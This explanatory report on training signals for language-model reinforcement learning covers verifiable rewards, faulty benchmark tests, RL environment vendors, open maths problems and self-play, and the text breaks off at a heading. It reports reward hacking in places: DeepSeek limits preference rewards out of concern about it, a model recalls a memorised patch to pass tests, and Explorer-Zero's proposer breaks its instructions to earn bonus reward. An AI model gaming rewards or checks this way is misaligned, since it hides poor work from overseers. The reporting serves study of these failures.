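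On hard problems, the model often learns nothing because every attempt in the group fails. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, eight attempts all fail 92% of the time, and sixteen all fail 85% of the time. If the chance is one in 10,000, sixteen attempts all fail 99.8% of the time. Automatic checks can mark answers to problems of any difficulty, but a model can only learn from them to repeat successes it has already had by chance.

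DeepSeek-R1-Zero was an early large test of how far automatic checks alone could improve a model. DeepSeek took its base model, skipped supervised fine-tuning and trained it with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The reward gave equal weight to getting the correct answer and to putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 steps. Its average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised that to 86.7%. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives 71.0% instead of 77.9%, the figure that circulated when the model came out.) Newer models have since passed these scores. No person showed R1-Zero how to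 reason during this training or marked its attempts, yet it began to check its work and try other approaches when one failed.

R1-Zero still relied heavily on human work. Its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of maths and code. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from their reasoning indirectly. People had written many of the practice problems for exams and competitions. DeepSeek concludes that base models already have considerable potential for reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power bring it out.

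### How DeepSeek combined the three kinds of marks

R1-Zero's output was hard to read, sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning, and was poor on general writing topics, none of which its rewards had covered. DeepSeek therefore added human and model judgements when it trained R1, the model it released for general use. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, a language model rewrote many more examples in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on this kind of material, then trained it with reinforcement learning on the following tasks.

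| Tasks | Number | What gives the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 26,000 | A program compares the answer with a reference answer |
| Programming competition problems | 17,000 | A program runs hidden tests |
| Bug fixes from real projects | 8,000 | A program runs the project's tests |
| Multiple-choice science questions | 22,000 | A program checks the chosen option |
| Logic problems | 15,000 | A program checks the answer |
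| General requests, for helpfulness | 66,000 | A reward model trained on DeepSeek-V3's comparisons |
| General requests, for harmlessness | 12,000 | A reward model trained on answers labelled safe or unsafe |

DeepSeek used programs to mark 88,000 tasks and reward models to mark 78,000, but the reward models played a much smaller part in training than these counts suggest. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the first of two reinforcement learning stages as using only rule-based rewards, to establish the model's reasoning before less dependable rewards were introduced. The second stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. For tasks without a reliable check, such as writing, DeepSeek relied on human annotation to create examples and kept reinforcement learning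 short.

The last stage improved R1's ratings from other models far more than its maths. Its score on ArenaHard, a test in which GPT-4 judges answers to general requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while its AIME score rose from 78.1% to 79.8%. Some of the ArenaHard gain may be specific to that test, because DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's judging format to produce the comparisons used to train its reward model. Still, R1-Zero had scored only 53.6 on ArenaHard with nearly the same AIME result, so learning to solve maths problems had taught it little about what people want from a chatbot.

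### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only draws out those the base model already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For example, on a test of two problems, a base model might solve the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 16%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both at least once, while the trained model still solves only the first.

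Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and problems with images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. For programming and images, the base models had already had some fine-tuning. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, the success rate with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

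A model can reach the right number in maths by bad reasoning, so lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' successes on later attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass every test.

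By contrast, a small model trained on worked solutions from R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* reports that small models trained this way also beat similar models trained with reinforcement learning. But this method needs a stronger model to learn from, so it can't explain how the strongest model improves.

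One reply is that the training runs were short and the models were small. The programming model that Yue and colleagues tested trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, and none of their models had more than 32 billion parameters. When they gave a model 32 attempts per problem in training instead of 8, it solved slightly more problems, though the base model still overtook it. They leave open whether much longer training would change the result.

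*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite. A model gets no training signal from a problem when every attempt fails, so a curriculum orders the problems so that easier ones prepare the model for harder ones. If practice raises the chance of solving a hard problem from one in 10,000 to one in 20, a group of sixteen attempts will more often than not include a success to learn from. The limit that Yue and colleagues found could therefore be partly due to the order and choice of problems.

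Their measure also doesn't account for the new abilities that reliability can create. Suppose a task has twenty steps and the model must get every one right. A base model that succeeds at each step 60% of the time will finish about once in 27,000 tries, so for practical purposes it can't do the task, even though it can do each step. If training raises its success rate to 95% per step, it will finish more than a third of the time. Yue and colleagues tested single questions, and they suggest that training over many rounds of interaction with an environment might produce the new abilities they didn't find. Their results are good evidence about short training on self-contained problems, but much weaker evidence about what a model could learn from long tasks.

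### Tests that reject good code

Everything so far has assumed that the automatic check is right. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 programming tasks, shows how hard that is to ensure. Each task comes from a real problem report in an open-source project. The model reads the report and writes a patch (a change to the code) without seeing the tests. Some tests check that the patch fixes the problem, and others check that it breaks nothing else. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from an older version to remove unfair ones.

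Many unfair tasks remained in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 tries. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the task description for at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Because OpenAI chose tasks that models were failing, that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if every other task were sound, about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks would be faulty.

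The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that depended on details the problem description didn't require. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a model could fix the problem and still fail because it gave its function a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't mentioned. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a patch that had fixed three.

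A model can pass tests like these if it has memorized the original patch. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

The same kind of fault in a training task would do more damage than a misleading score. DeepSeek's 8,000 bug-fixing tasks also came from real problem reports and used unit tests to check answers. Suppose eight attempts all fix the bug, but only one happens to use the function name that the tests require. That attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven other correct solutions get −0.38 each, so the model learns to guess or remember names. If none of the eight uses the name, the task wastes computing power.

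People can prevent this by checking the tests before training starts, which takes far less time than marking every attempt. Models can do part of that checking. OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then audited its 731 public tasks. In the audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these by running tests and studying failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decisions, identifying 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, and their reviews identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after the audit.

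The agents and their supervisor found most of the problems the engineers found, which suggests that reviewing tests will take people fewer hours as models improve. The two groups differed most on tests that check too little and accept incomplete solutions. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents and their supervisor. The engineers may have been too strict in some cases, but a test that passes bad work is especially dangerous in training, because the model receives a full reward for that work.

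### Code that passes the tests and still isn't good enough

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied how much unacceptable work passes automatic checks. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), it recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by AI models, mixed with 47 by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, without knowing who or what had written each one.

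The maintainers approved only 68% of those human patches, so METR treated 68% as the highest realistic score. Even with that adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Across the five models, the maintainers' adjusted scores averaged about 24 percentage points below the test scores. Some patches broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards.

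The comparison was unfair to the models because they had only one attempt, while a human programmer would usually revise the work after a review. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. But it also made approval easier by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later models may have narrowed the gap.

In its main calculation, METR assumes that maintainers would reject any patch that fails the tests, but OpenAI's audit casts doubt on this. METR checked the assumption on a small sample covering 27 tasks and found only one task where an acceptable patch had failed the tests. The two results are compatible because OpenAI examined tasks that a capable model kept failing, where faulty tests should be most common. But if METR's sample missed many such tasks, the real gap between tests and maintainers is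 smaller than 24 points.

Better tests would catch patches that break other code or leave the problem unsolved, and a model could write many of those tests. Code quality is harder to automate. The maintainers' standards are partly unwritten, and they don't apply them uniformly, since they rejected some patches that projects had already accepted. A reward model could learn from the many past reviews that open-source projects have stored, as InstructGPT's learned from contractors. But *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* points out that maintainers may change what they accept as AI agents write and review more of the code. A reward model trained only on old reviews would keep applying the old standards.

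## Problems set by people

People still choose many of the problems that models attempt and verifiers check. A fixed set of problems becomes less useful for training as models improve, so developers have to keep finding harder ones. Some researchers think the supply of harder problems limits how capable a learner can become.

### Whether a learner can outgrow its problems

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) argue in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* that practice can only make a learner as clever as its environment requires. In their example, a lone player puts black stones on a 19 × 19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player answers each move with a white stone, the game becomes Go, which has occupied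 people for thousands of years. To keep a learner improving, researchers therefore have to keep building richer environments, which is much like designing video games. The paper calls this bottleneck the "problem problem".

Leibo and colleagues propose letting learners challenge one another. Each time one player improves, its opponents face a new problem that nobody had to write. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that the players can end up repeating the same problems. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player learns to beat rock, then paper, then scissors, and then meets rock again.

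One reply to the argument, also based on Go, is that a learner may need a few rich environments from people rather than a constant supply of tasks. Once people had written the rules of Go, AlphaZero could master the game without any further problems from them. Mathematics is similar, since a few rules of inference allow an unlimited number of statements to prove. But slide decks and business plans have no rules that define success, so someone has to define it for each new kind of task.

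Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make a more precise version of the argument. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce a series of things, such as game strategies or aircraft designs, and tries to predict the later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after studying the first t items. The system is *open-ended* for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable:

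*novel: whatever t and T are, some item T′ after T is harder to predict, so ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)*

*learnable: studying more of the earlier items helps, so ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) when t < t′ < T*

A television showing random static fails the first test because, once the observer has learned that the static is random, each new picture is no harder to predict than the last. A television that someone keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

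By this definition, a model trained on a fixed dataset isn't open-ended for an observer who can model that dataset, because it eventually stops surprising them. A large supply of tasks may only delay this. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. It kept learning surprising new skills for about a month before the novelty levelled off, partly because the tasks weren't varied enough and partly because its network was too small.

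The argument's weak point is that it requires an observer who can absorb the whole dataset. No person can do that, and Hughes and colleagues accept that a model with broad enough knowledge may look open-ended to people. They think training on a fixed dataset would be a slow, inefficient way to produce superhuman AI, because people seldom record in full how they made their discoveries, so a dataset collected in advance would be poor at teaching a model to make its own. But they don't claim it could never work. They also describe a way around the limit, in which a model recombines ideas it has already learned while something outside it checks whether the results are valid.

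Felin and Holweg (2024), in the business strategy paper *Theory Is All You Need*, doubt that a language model could find new knowledge this way. They argue that such models predict from past data, while people reason from theories about what might be true. In their thought experiment, a language model trained in 1633 on everything written up to then is asked whether the Earth goes round the Sun. It would answer that Galileo was wrong, because far more texts put the Earth at the centre. A person can hold a belief that the existing data don't support and run experiments to produce new data. The Wright brothers, for example, worked out what to test by dividing flight into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. Felin and Holweg consider formulating problems a higher form of intelligence than solving them, and they saw no evidence that AI could formulate them.

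Their description fits a base model better than one trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards even a rare answer if it passes a check. The 1633 example is also a little unfair, because Galileo had a telescope and the imagined model has only a library. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company found the disproof while evaluating the model. A system that could only repeat the most common view in its training text would be unlikely to disprove a conjecture that mathematicians had studied for decades.

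Felin and Holweg said that they were describing the AI of their time and that later systems might acquire these abilities. The disproof is evidence against their claim that language models can't produce new knowledge except by a fluke, but it doesn't address their point about formulating problems, because a person posed the question the model worked on.

### How an RL environment is made

Supplying problems has become a business. Companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and AfterQuery sell training data to AI developers, including RL environments. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, explains the process using the example of an environment for making slides.

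Work on a new set of practice problems begins with something a model does badly. For example, a developer wants its model to make slides with clear text and a pleasant design, so it asks a vendor for practice material. The vendor builds a clone of PowerPoint where the model can learn to use the tools. A clone is more practical than the original because the developer can run many copies at once and reset each one after an attempt.

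The vendor then needs tasks and a way to grade them. No program can check whether a slide deck is good, so the vendor might hire management consultants and professional designers to write a rubric or grade sample decks. One task could provide a spreadsheet of quarterly sales and ask for five slides for a board meeting. The rubric might give 4 points if every chart agrees with the spreadsheet, 3 if each title states the slide's main point and 3 if all the text is large enough to read. A deck with one wrong chart that met the other two criteria would score 6 out of 10.

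Next, people try to break the environment. A tester might submit five slides that each have only an accurate chart and a short title. The slides would get full marks even if the board had asked why sales fell and they didn't explain it, so the experts would have to add an item about answering the question. The software needs testing too, because good work gets no reward when the clone fails to save a file. ChinaTalk notes that first versions can contain bugs like this or reward the wrong behaviour.

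The difficulty also has to suit the model, because it learns nothing from decks that all get the same score. An environment that was useful for last year's model may be too easy for this year's, and one made for a leading model may be too hard for a small one.

Programming environments require less invention. Vendors spend large sums on companies' private code, which records the bugs the companies' engineers found and how they fixed them. To make a task, a vendor restores the code to its state before a fix and asks the model to repair it. The engineers fixed the bugs as part of their ordinary work, so this is stored human input. The vendor still has to check the tests for the repair, since OpenAI found many faulty tests in tasks made from public code.

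The last step is to set a price. Vendors spend most of their money making the first copy, and further copies cost almost nothing to sell. An American developer may pay four or five times as much for an exclusive environment, to stop rivals from training on it. Vendors also hurry to sell, because an environment loses value as models improve. Chinese developers reportedly buy the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic because they know those products work. This saves them both time and computing power. According to a study that ChinaTalk cites, producing the attempts takes more than 70% of the time in this kind of training, and a bad environment wastes all of that time.

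### What the spending shows

ChinaTalk puts American vendors' sales of data to Chinese AI developers at roughly half a billion dollars. The figure includes RL environments and other kinds of data, but the newsletter doesn't explain how it calculated the total or what period the sales cover. It found at least nine American companies making such sales, relying partly on press reports and an anonymous source at a Chinese developer.

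Sales to China are only part of the market, and their share of revenue varies widely between vendors. Forbes reported that 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came from China, whereas AfterQuery reportedly earns half of its $100 million in annual recurring revenue there. Half a billion dollars of Chinese sales would imply a total market of $1 billion if every vendor were like AfterQuery, and $25 billion if every vendor were like Mercor. That range is too wide to estimate the size of the market, let alone to compare spending on experts with spending on computing.

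The sales show that developers with plenty of computing power and strong models still find human-made problems worth buying. That is good evidence that people currently supply something useful, but not that they are irreplaceable. Developers may buy problems because it is cheaper or easier than generating their own, just as companies that could generate their own electricity often buy it from the grid.

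Developers already have a cheaper substitute for some of this material. They can use a stronger model to make many good slide decks and then fine-tune their own model on them. ChinaTalk adds that a developer who waits long enough might as well have GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model since September 2026, make the slides or even the slide-making environment. Experts are therefore most valuable for tasks that no available model does well. Their work could lose much of its value if models learned to write good environments for skills they don't yet have, which is harder than copying a skill from a stronger model.

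Some of the money also pays for an advantage over competitors. An exclusive environment may cost several times as much as the same environment sold to multiple buyers, though it teaches a model no more. It is also unclear how much of a model's improvement comes from RL environments. ChinaTalk attributes the whole improvement from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 to training after the base model, which includes far more than purchased environments. It reports that Mistral Large 4 gained mostly from reinforcement learning, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seems to have gained more from fine-tuning on examples.

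### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematicians have left thousands of questions unanswered, and a developer can use them without hiring anyone to write them. OpenAI turned to these questions as it ran out of easier ones, which is an example of the problem problem. It first tested models on problems like those in school olympiads, then assembled sets of unsolved research problems, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI says it expanded these tests after its models' scores on existing maths benchmarks levelled off near the top.

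An open problem has no known answer to compare a model's answer with, but a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures that a model must prove or disprove in Lean. Most of them come from Paul Erdős, a mathematician famous for posing hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues these problems, picked the 68 from 652 that were still open in August 2026. Each would deserve a paper in a leading journal if a person had solved it.

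Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave each of five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247, in about 15 hours each. In further attempts, with larger budgets and other changes, it solved those two every time and three more at least once. Epoch AI also made 172 unsuccessful attempts that covered most of the remaining conjectures. In total, the attempts cost over $220,000.

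These scores may understate what the models can do in mathematics, because a model can find a good argument and still be unable to write it in Lean. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematics, but a later Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked an earlier result the argument relied on.

People contributed to the benchmark in several ways. Erdős and others asked the questions, and Bloom decided which were important. Volunteers and researchers had already written 50 of the conjectures in Lean for a public collection. A program translated the other 18, and Bloom checked that each translation matched the original problem. The models could also search 476,000 mathematics papers. But nobody had to mark the attempts, so developers could use conjectures like these for training as well as testing.

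Translation into Lean may soon need little human help, but choosing important questions is harder to automate. For another benchmark, a program translated 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Adamczewski and Bloom call that benchmark's mathematical significance uncertain. They also say that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. Hughes and colleagues had already warned that an open-ended system exploring all of mathematics might get lost in obscure theorems, and that people would need ways to steer it towards useful ones.

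In a much larger test, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI's staff then selected the results they considered especially important and grouped them into families, according to CHIP's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026). People therefore chose both the problems and the results to highlight, even if the model worked alone in between.

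If each of the 372 families answers a different question from the original list, the model produced something OpenAI thought worth publishing for about 9% of the problems. It may have solved others that the company found less interesting, and some of the published proofs may be wrong. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that only 127 of the solved problems come with code that a computer can check, and that OpenAI hasn't said which problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI has since withdrawn three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof (thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026).

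Outsiders also cannot use the model. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat claims about solving problems with one prompt as unverified until others can repeat the results. He questions how much human help the model had, which matters here even if every proof is correct.

Independent evidence supports at least some of the results. Epoch AI's record of solutions, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release. Bloom chose the conjectures before the release and without regard to what OpenAI's model could solve, so solving them is better evidence that the model can answer questions mathematicians care about than solving problems OpenAI selected would be. These results are only loosely comparable with Astra's two solutions in September, because OpenAI used a different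 model and didn't have to work within Epoch AI's limits.

Mathematicians are less sure how valuable the answers are. OpenAI consulted an independent group of nine mathematicians on how to publish the manuscripts. The group said the manuscripts included solutions to hundreds of open questions but has not endorsed them, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The group said the work of understanding the results begins with the release. It had earlier objected to companies testing unreleased models on research problems at all.

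In September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had made a related complaint in a letter that more than 8,000 other mathematicians signed. They warned that using open problems to test models could close lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. If they are right, the supply of good problems could shrink. Mathematicians often find their next question while struggling with the current one, so an answer that nobody understands may use up a problem without suggesting another. But OpenAI says the disproof of the unit distance conjecture has already inspired further work, which suggests people can learn from models' answers and find new questions in them.

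### Whether models can choose good research questions

Solving hundreds of open problems doesn't show that a model can tell which questions are worth asking. thezvi considers the October release historic but thinks nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures. Research on language models allows a more direct test, because experts can compare proposals from people and models without knowing which are which.

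For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 language-processing researchers to write ideas for new studies and to review ideas from both people and a language model. Reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human ones, though slightly less feasible. Judging by these ratings, the model seemed at least as good as the experts at finding new things to try.

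For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers randomly assigned ideas from both sources to 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying out the experiments and wrote a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas. The model's ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

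Both studies used a model from 2024 and covered a single field, so they are weak evidence of how well the models of late 2026 choose research questions. They are better evidence of how hard it is to train a model to choose well. A reward based on experts' first impressions would favour ideas that sound novel, including many that disappoint in practice. A reward based on results would be more reliable, but the second study needed more than 4,300 hours of skilled work to test 43 ideas, while a program can check a maths answer almost instantly. If AI systems did the experiments, each test would take far less human time, but someone or something would still have to judge whether the result was valuable.

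## Problems set by the model itself

A developer who can't buy enough hard problems can have the model write them. The idea comes from games. AlphaZero began with random moves and learned chess, Go and shogi without seeing a human game. In each position, a neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and a search program used those estimates to look several moves ahead. Training then adjusted the network to predict both the moves the search had picked and the result of the game. Because AlphaZero played against itself, its opponent improved as it did.

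People supplied the rules of the game and the definition of winning. These take up about a page of text, but they ensure that every position reached under the rules is a valid problem and that every finished game has a definite result. Both are hard to arrange outside games. When a language model makes up a maths problem, the problem may make no sense, or the model may have the wrong answer to it.

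AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, used a proof checker to grade its proofs, but most of its problems came from people. A language model translated a large collection of human-written maths problems into Lean, often producing several versions of each. Even a bad translation was useful, because it was still a precise statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. During the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof also generated variations of the competition's problems and trained on them. Together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard.

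### The proposer and the solver

Absolute Zero, a method published in 2025, removes the human problem statements. One language model is prompted to act either as the **proposer**, which writes problems, or as the **solver**, which answers them. The problems are about short Python programs. The solver has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples.

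Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, rebuilt this loop for the first kind of problem. One round works like this:

1. The proposer writes a program and an input. For example, the program might add up the squares of the even numbers in a list, and the input might be 3, 4, 7 and 8.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program twice. A filter rejects the problem if the program crashes or gives two different outputs. Here the output is 80 both times, so the filter accepts the problem and 80 becomes the correct answer.
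3. The solver sees the program and the input but not the output. It makes eight attempts, which serve to measure the difficulty. If two of them give 80, the solve rate is 25%.
4. The proposer's reward is one minus the solve rate, or 0.75.
5. The problem joins a pool. The solver practises on problems from the pool, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, and the group-relative update adjusts the model in both roles.

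R-Zero, another method from 2025, applies the idea to maths problems written in words, where no interpreter can supply the answer. It treats the most common of the solver's own answers as correct. It also uses two copies of the model, one as proposer and one as solver, and trains them in turn. Its proposer earns the most when half of the solver's answers match the most common one:

*R-Zero's difficulty reward = 1 − 2 × |solve rate − 0.5|*

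A solve rate of 25% therefore earns 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The two formulas favour different problems:

| Solve rate | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 12.5% | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero makes an exception for problems that the solver never gets right, since they may be impossible. Pu and colleagues left this exception out. In R-Zero, "solve rate" measures agreement among the solver's attempts. If six of the eight attempts give the same wrong answer, R-Zero records a solve rate of 75% and treats that answer as correct.

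There is a good argument for R-Zero's formula. Pass-or-fail rewards vary most when half the attempts pass, so the solver should learn most from those problems. However, when Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, used a formula of this kind in Absolute Zero, final accuracy fell by 2%. They concluded that R-Zero's gains probably come from other parts of the system. One candidate is its penalty for similar problems, without which the proposer could keep repeating one type of problem that earns a high reward.

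### What "zero data" leaves out

Names like Absolute Zero mean that no person wrote the practice problems. The systems still start from a base model trained on human writing, and people designed Python and wrote its interpreter. Pu and colleagues started their loop with a pool of 32 example problems, and for every system, people wrote prompts explaining what a good problem looks like.

The base model affects which problems the proposer comes up with. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several models write 1,000 requests each without any examples, then measured how many distinct kinds of request each set contained. The most common topics differed from model to model. DeepSeek-V4 produced the equivalent of about 12 kinds and GPT-5.5 about 11, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2 produced fewer. When the proposer could draw on a pool of 175 existing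 examples, the figure rose to about 29, compared with 20 for the examples themselves. A small amount of seed data can therefore widen the range of problems considerably. Without it, the range depends on the proposer's earlier training.

Benchmarks are another easily missed human contribution. The developers of J-Zero, a later system, stop training when its average benchmark score starts to fall, and keep the version from just before the decline. The model never trains on the benchmark questions, but people's choice of questions still determines which version is kept.

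### Self-set tasks compared with human ones

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) directly compared tasks that models set themselves with tasks set by humans. The models practised in three simulated worlds. ALFWorld is a household described in text, ScienceWorld is a text world for simple science tasks, and AppWorld contains imitation apps, such as a music player and a payment service, that a model operates for an imaginary user.

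The proposer first explores the world, then announces a task and carries it out. In one of its later tasks, the proposer looked through a user's favourite songs, created a playlist called "Evening Reflections: Melancholic Melodies" and added four songs. It then wrote an instruction asking for that playlist. The app's final state became the answer key. The solver starts from the same point, is given only the instruction, and succeeds if its changes match the proposer's. Because the proposer has already produced the result, the task must be possible.

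The proposer can also save checkpoints along the way, such as the moment when the new playlist exists. A solver that fails the whole task earns a share of the reward for the checkpoints it reached. If all sixteen attempts at a task with three checkpoints fail, an attempt that reached two of them scores 0.67 and one that reached none scores 0, so the update can still reinforce the better attempt. By the end of training in AppWorld, about 22% of attempts earned nothing, compared with 39% in a version without checkpoints.

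The proposer earns R-Zero's difficulty reward plus 0.3 for each checkpoint and 0.3 for each different type of action. These bonuses can exceed the difficulty reward. In the playlist task, the proposer saved the login step as a checkpoint, against the instructions in its prompt, and the filter didn't catch it. This may be a mild case of reward hacking.

The table gives the percentage of test tasks that each model completed. The models had 4 billion parameters in the first two worlds and 30 billion in AppWorld.

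| World | Before training | Self-set tasks | Human tasks | Self-set, then human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 17.14 | 85.07 | 95.71 | 98.57 |
| ScienceWorld | 7.03 | 42.92 | 49.63 | 63.26 |
| AppWorld | 25.15 | 59.67 | 62.65 | 69.20 |

Human tasks gave better results in all three worlds, but self-set tasks produced 84% to 92% of that improvement. The difference in AppWorld was about as large as the variation between repeated tests of the same model. Practising on self-set tasks and then human tasks worked best in all three worlds, which suggests that the two are partly complementary. But the models trained on both also had 200 more training steps, so some of their advantage could come from the extra practice.

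The proposer needed feedback from the simulated world to write useful tasks, though it didn't need a person to write them. When Liu and colleagues had it write tasks from a description of the world, without acting in it, the AppWorld score was 29.46. Exploration raised the score to 45.83, and adding checkpoints raised it to 59.67. In ScienceWorld, training on tasks written without exploration lowered the model's score to 4.80. The version without exploration also had no demonstrated result to use as an answer key, so it used the most common outcome of the solver's attempts.

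People had already built those worlds. AppWorld reports that generating its data took five months. Explorer-Zero replaces the training tasks and their answer checks, but it can't practise with an app that nobody has built.

A second comparison comes from business planning, where companies use optimisation software such as Gurobi to find, say, the cheapest delivery schedule that meets every deadline. Someone first has to translate the situation into equations. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had one model invent such situations, write the equations and then try to recover them from the description alone. Gurobi calculated the best result for both the original and the recovered equations, and the model's attempt scored well if the two results matched. Earlier methods had used between 10,000 and 200,000 annotated examples, in some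 cases with eight or twelve experts involved. Jiang and colleagues report matching the best of these methods with no such examples.

The Gurobi check can confirm that a set of equations has a best solution, but not that the description in words matches the equations. If the equations include a deadline that the proposer leaves out of the description, a solver that reads the description correctly will be marked wrong.

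### What happens without the filter

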